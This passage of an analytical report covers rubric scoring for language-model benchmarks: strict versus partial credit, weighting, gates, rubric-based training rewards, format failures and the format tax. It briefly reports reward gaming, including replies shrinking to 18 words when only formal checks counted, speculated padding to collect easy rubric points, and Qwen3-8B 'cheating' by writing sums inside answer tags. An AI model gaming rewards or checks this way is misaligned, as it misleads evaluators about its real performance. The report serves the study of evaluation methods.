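Procedural tasks average 20.1 criteria, so a model would need to pass nearly 97% of them to have an even chance of meeting every one, if failures were independent. Because failures cluster, the real requirement is probably lower. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list a task's requirements before answering, the criterion pass rate rose by 5.12 points, to 81.13%, and the strict pass rate, which counts only answers that meet every criterion, rose by 5.59 points. If failures were independent, the same gain in the criterion pass rate would have raised the strict pass rate only from about 1% to 3%.

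The criterion pass rate depends on how the tester averages the results. The 76.01% figure pools all the criteria, so a task with 59 criteria counts far more than a task with five. Zhong and colleagues also calculated the share of criteria met in each task and averaged those shares, weighting every task equally, which gave 71.87%. GPT-5.1 must therefore have met a larger share of the criteria in longer rubrics. This may partly explain why procedural tasks, which have the longest rubrics in CL-bench, don't have the lowest strict scores.

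### Whether the rule changes the ranking

FinFIRST is useful for comparing scoring rules because Wang and colleagues published several scores for the same answers. They tested 15 model configurations in September 2026. Experts divided each task's 100 points among an average of 5.7 criteria. The table shows six of the configurations, with their ranks among all 15 in brackets. The last two columns cover the 118 tasks in which Wang and colleagues could separate the answer from the evidence for it.

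| Model | Weighted score | Strict pass rate | Correct answers, of 118 | Correct and fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.61% (1) | 69.11% (2) | 91 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.92% (2) | 71.54% (1) | 92 | 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.83% (4) | 59.35% (5) | 89 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.61% (5) | 60.98% (4) | 84 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.75% (8) | 44.72% (12) | 78 | 51 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 76.64% (9) | 56.91% (6) | 77 | 68 |

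The leader changes with the rule, but the change is less meaningful than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 88 tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 85, a small gap in a test of this size. Wang and colleagues also counted missing outputs as failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol had six of them to Claude Opus 5's one. On only the tasks with an output, the weighted scores would be 90.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.3% for Claude Opus 5, so the same model would lead under both rules. (That comparison is slightly generous to GPT-5.6 Sol if the six missing tasks were hard ones.)

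Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash have nearly the same weighted score and number of correct answers, but Gemini's strict pass rate is 12 points lower. About a third of Gemini's correct answers lacked complete evidence. Someone who only wants the figure could use either model, but an analyst who has to defend the figure to a client would do better with GLM-5.3-Flash. Readers need the last two columns to see this, because the weighted score and strict pass rate don't show it on their own.

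In *MMCL-Bench*, the leader is the same under both rules. GPT-5.4 with reasoning solved 26.5% of the 102 tasks and met 76.6% of the criteria. Below it, the order changes:

| Model | Strict pass rate | Criterion pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 26.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.6% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.6% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 67.6% |
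| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 14.7% | 59.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is fifth on strict passes and tied for second on criteria. But only six tasks separate second place from last on the strict measure, and the standard error of a 20% pass rate on 102 tasks is about four percentage points. Chen and colleagues use strict scoring so that partial understanding doesn't count as success. That is sensible for a test of whether a model has learned a rule, but it makes the ranking in the middle of the table noisier.

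### How much the weights matter

A tester who gives partial credit has to decide how much each criterion counts. Lau and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the weights the bankers had chosen. They recalculated the scores of nine models with equal weights, with a narrower scale (1, 2, 4 and 6) and with a much steeper one (1, 9, 25 and 100). They also tripled the weight of each of the rubric's six categories, such as presentation or technical correctness, one at a time.

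GPT-5.4 came first every time. The only change in the ranking was a swap between two adjacent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose original scores were 53.6% and 53.2%. With 150 criteria per task and 100 tasks, differences in weighting mostly average out.

Weights matter more when the aim is to pick the better of two answers. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins because it meets more of the criteria.

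Yang and colleagues derive the weights from comparisons between criteria. For each pair, a model decides which criterion matters more for the user's request. The method asks twice, with the order reversed, and treats the pair as equal if the answers disagree. The result goes into a matrix whose entry *a*ᵢⱼ is a fixed number *α* if criterion *i* matters more, 1/*α* if criterion *j* does, and 1 if they are equal. If the entries are consistent, there is exactly one set of weights adding up to 1 for which

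*a*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢ / *w*ⱼ,

and it is the matrix's principal eigenvector. If the comparisons contradict each other too much (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the model reviews them, and the eigenvector supplies a compromise for whatever inconsistency remains.

For example, suppose *α* is 3 and a model judges every content criterion in the Wingspan rubric more important than every formal one, but finds no other differences. The content criteria would get three times the weight of the formal ones, as in the third row of the first table. Eleven criteria take 110 queries, which is manageable, but 150 criteria would take 22,350.

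On six sets of paired answers with known preferences, this method picked the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Asking a model to assign weights raised accuracy by less than a point on four sets and lowered it on two. The gains from pairwise comparison are probably slightly overstated, since Yang and colleagues chose *α* and the threshold for reviewing contradictions separately for each set. However, the method still beat the strongest alternative on average for every value of *α* from 2 upwards that they tried.

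Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about weighting. They held the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the way of combining them:

| Way of combining the verdicts | Correct choices, DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge | Correct choices, Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights from 1 to 5 | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| The same, adjusted by a scheme that reduces the weight of correlated criteria | 72.20% | 73.27% |
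| Weights passed down a tree of broader and narrower criteria | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| The tree with the same adjustment | 72.53% | 71.33% |

They conclude that elaborate aggregation adds little. But their simplest method already weights the criteria by importance, and they didn't test equal weights, so their result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that some weighting is better than none.

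The studies disagree about the scheme for correlated criteria. Yang and colleagues found that on all six sets it beat weights assigned directly by a model, by up to 2.9 points, while Qian and colleagues found no consistent benefit. The choice of data may explain much of the disagreement. On RubricBench, which both teams used, Yang and colleagues found a difference of only 0.2 points.

In a procedural test, rough importance weights are worth having if the score will decide between individual answers. A more elaborate scheme needs to be shown to work better on the tester's own data. For ranking models over many tasks, whether the tester gives partial credit matters more than how the rubric items are weighted.

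### Gates in practice

A gated score can apply all-or-nothing scoring to essential criteria and tolerate some failures on the rest. Poeltl and colleagues use such a rule for their 101 spreadsheet tasks. An agent must get every final calculation right, which a program checks. It may then violate at most one other criterion from the most important group, two from the second, three from the third and two from the least important.

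The tolerance exists partly because the judge makes errors. It wrongly flags 1.82% of the criteria that a workbook meets, and it grades up to 109 criteria per workbook. If its errors are independent, a rule with no tolerance would pass only 0.9818¹⁰⁹, or about 14%, of perfect workbooks graded on 109 criteria. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that 94.6% would pass with the permitted violations. Because the tolerance also lets some workbooks with real faults pass, the researchers describe the pass rate as an upper bound. Even so, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed only 16% of the tasks.

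One failure resembles the Wingspan case but is better justified. Agents had to model a company's finances day by day for ten years and answer 130 questions about the results. Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Cowork product, was the only agent to answer all 130 correctly. It still failed because it had fixed the dates and the ten-year horizon in the workbook, and its financial model broke when key inputs changed substantially. These were two violations in the most important group, where the rule permits only one.

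That result is defensible because people use a financial model to work out what happens if a deal closes later or costs more, and this one was unreliable for that. It would still seem harsh to someone who needed only the 130 answers. Poeltl and colleagues also gave every agent a written set of house standards, so that none would lose marks for breaking a convention it couldn't have known. The model's unreliability is therefore a better reason to fail a correct answer than Wingspan's set restatement, which nobody asked for.

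The definition of a pass can change the result substantially. On the same BankerToolBench tasks, GPT-5.4 has a weighted score of about 58%. It passes 16% of tasks if a pass means a weighted score above 80%, and 2% if a pass means meeting every criterion of weight 10.

Lau and colleagues chose the 80% threshold by comparing scores with 172 ratings that bankers gave to the agents' deliverables. Deliverables above the threshold were 3.35 times as likely as the others to need only light edits or none. Deliverables that one banker rated that highly were 3.68 times as likely as the others to get the same rating from a second banker. The threshold is therefore almost as informative as another banker's opinion. However, it was chosen because it performed best on those ratings, so it looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. The bankers didn't consider any of the deliverables ready to send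 as they were.

For a procedural task, the gate should also include any formatting or reporting criterion that the answer must meet to be usable, such as the exact label that an alarm searches for in an event log.

### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers also use rubric scores to train models, in which case the rule for combining verdicts affects what a model learns. As Qian and colleagues describe it, Gunjal and colleagues' method, *Rubrics as Rewards*, has a judge mark a response against criteria written for the task and combines the verdicts into one number. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

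Many such methods have the model write several responses to the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the responses get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. This is a serious problem for all-or-nothing rewards. If a model passes 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 has only about a 15% chance of containing a pass.

The training signal can be scarce even with partial credit. Lau and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 3 4B and 32B, on 80 of their banking tasks. More than half of the attempts scored zero, and the smaller model's scores varied on only 60 of the tasks. Training still raised that model's average on 20 other tasks from 1% to 13%, and the larger model's from 3% to as much as 14%. An all-or-nothing reward would have been close to useless, since no leading model they tested met even the top-weighted criteria on more than 2%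 of tasks.

Weights can also affect training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on rubric scores, using either equal weights or weights from their pairwise comparisons. They then measured how often each model's answers beat a reference model's, correcting for length. Qwen2.5-3B won 16.7% of the time before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with the pairwise weights. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%.

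None of these studies trained a model on an all-or-nothing reward for comparison, but simple arithmetic shows how the incentives differ. Suppose that a model meets each of *n* criteria independently with probability *p*, and that it improves its chance on one of them by a small amount *δ*. The expected reward rises by

*δ* / *n* with equal weights, and by *δ* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹ under all-or-nothing scoring.

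For 17 criteria, the equal-weights gain is always 0.059*δ*. The all-or-nothing gain is 0.012*δ* when the model meets 76% of the criteria and 0.52*δ* when it meets 96%. The two gains are equal at about 84%. Partial credit is therefore the stronger incentive when a model still misses many criteria, but an all-or-nothing reward is a stronger incentive to fix the last fault in a nearly perfect model.

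Equal weights also encourage a model to collect the easy points first. In the Wingspan rubric, a friendly tone earns as much as finding the fewest turns. In an extreme case, the replies of Goldstein and colleagues' model shrank to 18 words when only formal checks counted. An all-or-nothing reward prevents a model from trading hard points for easy ones, but it gives no credit to an answer that misses even one arbitrary criterion. A model trained on many rubrics like Wingspan's might learn to open every answer by restating the user's position, in case the rubric requires it.

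A gated reward would avoid some of both problems:

reward = logic × (*a* + (1 − *a*) × form)

With *a* = 0.8, GPT-5.1's Wingspan plan would score between 0.83 and 0.90, and a plan with an illegal move would score zero, however well presented. A model that rarely gets the logic right would still score zero on most attempts, but less often than under all-or-nothing scoring. If it met each Wingspan criterion 76% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all five content criteria in 25% of attempts and all eleven criteria in 5%.

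## Measuring how many failures are formal

Scoring logic and form separately is worthwhile if many answers pass on one and fail on the other. The published CL-bench results don't include a count of such answers, but they put an upper limit on the number.

### Format errors in CL-bench

Dou and colleagues labelled the errors in each model's failed answers. "Context ignored" means the model overlooked something in the material, "context misused" means it applied the material wrongly, and "format error" means it broke a formatting instruction. Across the ten models, 33.0% to 45.8% of failures include a format error.

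One failed answer can have several labels, so these figures don't show how many answers failed only because of their format. The table covers six of the models, and its last column is calculated from the other three columns.

| Model | Context ignored | Context misused | Format error | Most that could be format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% | 34.0% |
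| o3 | 59.7% | 65.1% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 58.8% | 65.8% | 36.0% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% | 33.9% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% | 33.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 misused the context in 66.0% of its failures, so at most 34.0% can be failures of format alone. This share could be as low as zero for every model, because the percentages for the two context labels add up to more than 100%, so every failure could have at least one of them.

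GPT-5.1 failed 76.3% of the tasks, for a score of 23.7%. Ignoring its format errors would leave that score unchanged if every failed answer with a format error also had another error, and would raise it to 50.6% if none did.

### The 281 near misses

An answer that misses only one criterion has only one reason for failing, so overlapping labels aren't a problem. In Zhong and colleagues' run of GPT-5.1, 281 tasks failed this way, and 75.3% of the missed criteria were specification items, which are set by local rules. That is about 212 tasks, or 11% of the benchmark. Counting these as passes would raise the strict pass rate from 22.6% to about 34%.

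Even the figure of 212 is uncertain. No whole number of tasks out of 281 gives 75.3%, because 211 is 75.1% and 212 is 75.4%. The percentage may be an average over several runs, or it may exclude the criteria the two classifiers disagreed on. The paper's appendix gives no other denominator. If 22.0% of the near misses were ambiguous, as in the benchmark as a whole, excluding them would reduce the count to about 165 tasks. The strict pass rate would then rise to about 31%.

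The denominator also affects how surprising the 75.3% is. Specification items make up 71% of the clearly labelled criteria, so a model that missed criteria at random would produce a figure close to that. GPT-5.1 met specification items slightly more often than content items (76.7% against 73.4%), so they account for about 68% of its clearly labelled misses, and 75.3% is only modestly higher. But if the denominator includes the ambiguous criteria, the right comparison is 54%, and specification items are much more common among the near misses than among misses in general.

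### Specification is wider than form

Forgiving every missed specification item would forgive real mistakes too. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the model analyses how well a rowing crew keeps time. The context defines a score:

sync score = 100 − 0.5 × *a* − 0.3 × *s* − 5 × *k*

Here *a* is the rowers' average timing offset in milliseconds, *s* is the average spread of those offsets, and *k* is the number of seats that are more than 50 milliseconds off. A crew loses efficiency only if its score is below 90.

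In the answer that passed, *a* was 15.9, *s* was 1.3 and *k* was 0, which gave a score of 91.7 and no efficiency loss. GPT-5.1's ordinary answer gave a score of 87% and an efficiency loss of 0.9%, which it converted into 3.2 seconds over a 2,000-metre race and 15 watts of wasted power. It missed seven of the 21 criteria. Zhong and colleagues describe all seven as failures to comply with the local standard of analysis, but a rowing coach would consider the numbers wrong.

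The paper divides most specification items into eight kinds and gives GPT-5.1's pass rate on each. This report adds the last two columns of this table, which show the number of unmet items, calculated from the pass rate, and a rough judgment about form.

| Kind of item | Items | Met | Unmet items | About form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation or edge case | 7,508 | 81.0% | 1,427 | Rarely |
| Exclusion | 2,573 | 80.1% | 512 | Sometimes |
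| Ordering | 2,205 | 68.4% | 697 | Sometimes |
| Prescribed structure | 1,663 | 78.4% | 359 | Mostly |
| Grounding in a source | 1,085 | 79.1% | 227 | Rarely |
| Completeness | 805 | 65.9% | 275 | Sometimes |
| Exact phrase | 525 | 66.4% | 176 | Mostly |
| Role, tone and style | 210 | 59.1% | 86 | Mostly |

The model did worst on role, tone and style, but these items are too few to add much to the total. The three kinds that are mostly formal make up 17% of the unmet items in the table. Exclusion, ordering and completeness items may or may not be formal. For example, a ban on bulleted lists is formal, but a ban on a dangerous tool isn't. Counting all items of these kinds as formal too raises the share to 56%.

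If the near misses have the same mix, between 35 and 119 of the 212 tasks failed only because of their form. Counting those as passes would raise the strict pass rate to between 24% and 29%, not 34%. This estimate is rough because the near misses may have a different mix, and some validation items are partly formal, like the exact warning label in the event log.

### Failures the near-miss count gets wrong

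The count leaves out answers that missed more than one criterion, even if all the criteria they missed were formal. The Wingspan plan missed at least three criteria, so it wouldn't be among the 281. Zhong and colleagues describe most of GPT-5.1's failures as near misses, but only 19% of the failed answers missed exactly one criterion. The rest missed about six on average, and nobody has checked how many of those answers missed only formal criteria.

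The count also includes some answers that should have passed. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, about 70 of the 281 near misses (a quarter) would be answers that met every criterion but had one marked as failed. This estimate uses the average rubric length of 16.6 criteria and assumes that the judge's errors are independent and that it never wrongly passes a criterion.

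Zhong and colleagues checked their near misses by removing the one missed criterion from each task and rerunning the whole process three times. After this change, 99% of the tasks passed. But the model wrote new answers in these runs, so the check doesn't show whether the original verdicts were right. It is also unclear whether a task had to pass every run or only one. If one was enough, a 78% chance of passing each run would produce a 99% pass rate.

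Their main experiment, in which GPT-5.1 listed the requirements first and repaired its draft, can't show how many failures are formal either. Three annotators compared the old and new answers to 100 tasks that had changed from fail to pass, without knowing which was which, and confirmed the change in 92. But the repairs improved content as well as form. The pass rate rose from 73.4% to 77.5% on content items and from 76.7% to 82.1% on specification items, so some of the newly passed answers must have been wrong before.

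### Giving form its own score

A test designed to separate formal failures from wrong answers can avoid most of this guesswork. In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, Baxi (2025) had nine models explain ideas such as recursion and photosynthesis in exactly 35 words. Three judge models scored each explanation from 0 to 10 for length and, separately, for accuracy. A perfectly accurate explanation of 41 words would score 6 or 7 for length and 10 for accuracy.

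Baxi reports a weak correlation (0.193) between the two scores and concludes that lack of knowledge isn't why models miss the word limit. The study's data are weaker than its design because the paper reports them inconsistently. The list of models in the methods doesn't match the one in the figures. The paper gives an average length score of 6.54 out of 10 for medium-length prompts, but a later table for the same prompts shows no model above 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

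Each answer can be right or wrong in content and right or wrong in form, which makes four groups. The purely formal failures are the answers with correct content and incorrect form. Counting them is more useful to a tester than computing a correlation.

Researchers can also track format failures during the main test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary in which each of 100 common words stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. The model had to put the new total, and nothing else, between two answer tags. The researchers recorded a format failure if the tags were missing or contained anything other than a whole number.

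Format failures were generally around 10% of answers, but accuracy fell by much more. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. When half of a model's answers are wrong, a format-failure rate of 10% can explain at most a fifth of the errors.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers. They slowly lost accuracy when they had to maintain a running total, and did even worse when they also had to look up the numbers. This is good evidence that the remaining errors came from tracking a changing state.

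The exception was Qwen3-8B, which had a higher rate of format failures because it wrote whole sums inside the tags, such as "39 + 51 = 90". The experiment didn't allow the model to show working, so Sinha and colleagues counted this as cheating. A more lenient program that read only the last number would have accepted the answer, but it would have changed the test, because the other models had to answer without writing out the sum. A format failure can therefore be a sign of a problem with the calculation.

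### Repairing small slips before grading

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) measured the effect of strict form more directly by grading the same answers twice. They asked 24 models to prove 400 small logic problems in a simple formal language, which the prompt described and illustrated with examples. A strict checker rejected a proof at its first error. A second checker repaired minor slips, such as a missing bracket or an extra semicolon, and rejected only proofs it couldn't repair.

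One proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro used otherwise sound reasoning but failed the strict check because of how it grouped three statements joined by "and". The language groups "A and B and C" as "A and (B and C)". Gemini treated it as "(A and B) and C", which means the same thing but breaks a stated rule.

The repairs raised scores by 19 percentage points on average. The last column of this table shows what share of the proofs that failed strict grading passed after repair.

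| Model | Strict score | Score after repairs | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 97% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 85% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% | 57% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 21% | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 6% |

Among the stronger models, more than four in five failures came from slips. GPT-4o's proofs usually had deeper problems. Repairing the slips raised GPT-5.1's score by 19 points and GPT-4o's by only 5, so a strict score understates the stronger models much more than it does GPT-4o.

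The second checker also accepts proofs with some small errors of logic, so the gain isn't purely formal. For example, it accepts a proof that uses the rule for extracting the first half of an "and" statement where the second half is needed. GPT-5.1's proofs required 131 syntax repairs and 156 of this broader kind. GPT-5.2's required 71 syntax repairs and 8 of the broader kind, so its 14-point gain is closer to a measure of formal errors alone.

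These rates probably don't carry over to CL-bench. Leading models solve nearly all of the logic problems, so most of their remaining failures are slips. CL-bench's tasks are harder, so a larger share of the failures is likely to come from the reasoning.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also argue for keeping the strict score. They note that the language takes only a few pages to describe and resembles many in the models' training data. A model that can't follow a handful of clear rules, even with examples, has failed the first part of the test, which is to learn those rules. This argument applies to CL-bench only for rules that are in the context.

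### When the steps themselves go wrong

Execution errors can be as common as formal ones, particularly in long procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step combined two earlier results, for example "S5 = S4 / S2", and the model had to put the final value between answer tags. Average accuracy fell from 63% for the shortest procedures to 20% for the longest.

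Formatting failures, meaning answers the grading program couldn't read, made up 28.8% of the wrong answers on the shortest procedures (5 steps) and 43.1% on the longest (95 steps). If those shares apply to all 15 models, the program couldn't read about 11% of all answers on the shortest procedures and 34% on the longest, and accuracy among the answers it could read still fell from about 71% to 31%.

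The researchers also used a program to check whether each intermediate value a model wrote followed from the model's own earlier values. For the ten models that usually showed their working, the average share of steps completed before the first error fell from 88.8% to 28.4%. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but the share of first errors that came from losing track of the procedure, for instance by skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result, rose from 22.5% in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest.

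Most of the decline therefore comes from mistakes in carrying out the procedure rather than from formatting. Errors also tend to start early, so an unreadable answer to a 95-step procedure is unlikely to contain a correct result.

The test has a formal problem of its own, which Panda and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt requires the model to show every intermediate step but also to output only the tagged answer. The grading program scores the first tagged answer wherever it appears. Olmo-3-7B gave a tagged answer of 42, the example number in the prompt, for a procedure whose result was 8. The paper also prints a correct calculation of the same procedure by the same model.

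Their tables allow one of the few available estimates of how often a model carries out a procedure correctly but is marked wrong on the final answer. Among the ten models that usually showed their steps, between 4% (Nemotron 3 Nano) and 24% (OpenThinker2-7B) of wrong answers came with working in which every visible step was correct. Not all of these are formatting failures. Some models may have lost marks for rounding, because the step check allows an error of 0.1% while the final answer has to match to three decimal places.

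Answers with a correct final value despite an incorrect step were also common, making up 12% to 20% of all answers for seven of the ten models. A tester who forgave formatting failures but checked only the final value would still credit many answers with faulty working.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

A similar question caused a public argument in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and used a simulator to check every move. The models did well on small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. Panda and colleagues note that the models could fail even when the prompt included the full solution procedure. The paper's title suggests that the models' reasoning was less real than it looked.

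One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes

2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The method is the same for any number of disks, but each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table's token counts assume ten tokens (word fragments) per move. The last column assumes that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

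| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Critics objected that the larger puzzles tested how much a model could write. In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that the full lists of moves exceeded the models' output limits and that some models had said in their answers that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves, models wrote correct ones. Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the simulator had marked models wrong for not solving them.

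*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Varela et al., 2025) then repeated two of the experiments. The models solved the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so they didn't have to give one very long answer, but they still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models succeeded even with more than 100 pairs of travellers.

The river-crossing result was therefore largely the test's fault. For the Tower of Hanoi, the output limit is a good explanation for 15 disks and a poor one for eight, since 255 moves take up only a few pages. Sinha and colleagues offer a better one. The models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, so they evidently knew it, and what failed was the execution. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is

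ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A model that rarely makes a mistake on any single move could therefore still see its success rate collapse completely between a puzzle of six disks (63 moves) and one of ten (1,023). In practice the error rate isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a reasoning mode made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the conversation, while the reasoning models they tested did not.

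Their figures also give an idea of how much models differed in 2025. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers from the dictionary in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Adding numbers is not the same as moving disks, but GPT-5 could add more numbers than there are moves in the solution for eleven disks.

A rubric writer would count a wrong move as a failure of content even if the model knew the method, because a reader who follows the list of moves will get stuck. A list that stops early and says so is more like a formal failure. If a simulator returns only "solved" or "not solved", its result doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid puzzles graded this way for that reason, and keep their problems short enough that no model can run out of space.

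### Correcting the form and regrading

Anyone with a set of failed answers can measure formal failures by correcting the form, leaving everything else alone, and grading the answers again:

1. Label every criterion as content or form before looking at the answers.
2. Draw about 200 failed answers at random, including those that missed several criteria.
3. Have an editor correct only the form. The editor may cut, join and reorder sentences, repeat facts from the user's request, and write out a tally that follows from the stated moves. The editor may not correct a number, supply a missing step or make a choice that the model left open.
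4. Have a second person compare the two versions and reject any edit that changes the content.
5. Run the judge on the edited answers and, separately, on the unedited ones, using the full rubric both times.
6. Count how many answers in each set now pass, and subtract the second number from the first.

Regrading the unedited answers is necessary because a judge can grade the same text differently on a second pass. If 30 of the 200 edited answers passed and 8 of the unedited ones did, the edits would account for about 22 passes, or 11% of failures, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. For a model like GPT-5.1, which fails about 77% of CL-bench's tasks, passing the answers that failed only on form would then add about 8.5 points to the strict pass rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 13.

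If the editor is a language model, its prompt should contain the answer, the formal criteria and the facts it may repeat, but not the rulebook or manual. Otherwise it may correct mistakes in the content without being asked. Zhong and colleagues' repair step had access to the full context, which is appropriate for improving answers but not for finding out why they failed.

The individual verdicts also need checking. If a content criterion changes from "not met" to "met", either the editor added content or the judge had missed correct content because of how the answer presented it. The second case is a false fail and should count toward the judge's error rate.

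The hardest part is deciding what the editor may add. An editor could shorten the Wingspan answer and restate the starting position, but could not name a row and column for each bird, because GPT-5.1 never chose them. The corrected plan would still fail under the rules above.

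## When a format requirement changes the reasoning itself

Correcting the format of a failed answer can show that its content was right, but not whether the format requirement made the content worse. Suppose a system prompt asks for a board-game plan in JSON, a notation with labelled fields that programs can read, and the model plays a bird card without the required resources. An editor who corrects only the format has to leave the illegal move in place, so the answer counts as a failure of content. But the same model might have found a legal plan if the prompt had let it write freely.

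To measure this effect, researchers ask the same questions with and without a format requirement and grade only whether the answers are right. The difference is known as the format tax:

format tax = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the required format

### Ten models and four formats

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. The formats were simple, with only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, describe a reply by Will Kurt, who used the same datasets and found that structured output improved the answers. Kurt argued that the original prompts for free text and structured output weren't comparable.

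*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) made a broader comparison, testing ten models on 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The models answered in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and every format had separate parts for the reasoning and the answer. A right answer counted even if its format was broken, so purely formal failures did not lower the scores.

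The table shows results averaged over the three kinds of question and the available formats. The last two columns show the change from free text in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy in free text | Format requested | Format requested and forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight* | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
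| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| *Closed* | | | |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy. Of the four closed models, only the older GPT-5 nano did worse when the prompt merely requested a format. The open-weight models are fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and four closed models are too few to show that closed models in general no longer have the problem.

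"Forced" refers to constrained decoding. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. Constrained decoding first removes every token that would break the format and rescales the rest:

forced probability of a valid token = its original probability / total probability of all valid tokens

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the loss comes mostly from requesting a format rather than forcing the model to follow it. Many researchers had blamed forcing, because it can push a model towards text it would rarely have written. Across the open-weight models, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with a requested format and 55.7% with a forced one, so the request accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. In a closer comparison using identical prompts, 39 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and 36 of them showed it without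 forcing.

Forcing a format can still lower scores sharply in some cases. GPT-5.4 nano scored 59 points lower on maths with forced XML, often because it filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo found that constrained decoding often helps base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, but often hurts instruction-tuned models on generation tasks.

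A strict rubric could hide forcing's harm to reasoning. In the open-weight models' results, forcing raised the share of answers in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. If validity and correctness were unrelated, the strict score, which counts only answers that are both valid and correct, would rise from about 32% to 51% even though the models had reasoned slightly worse.

Grading errors can also look like bad reasoning. Lee and colleagues first graded the maths answers with a program and found an average loss of 10.1 points. The program had marked correct answers wrong when they were in unexpected notation, such as "10%" where the key had "10". Regrading with a model judge reduced the loss to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss in reasoning came from the original grader.

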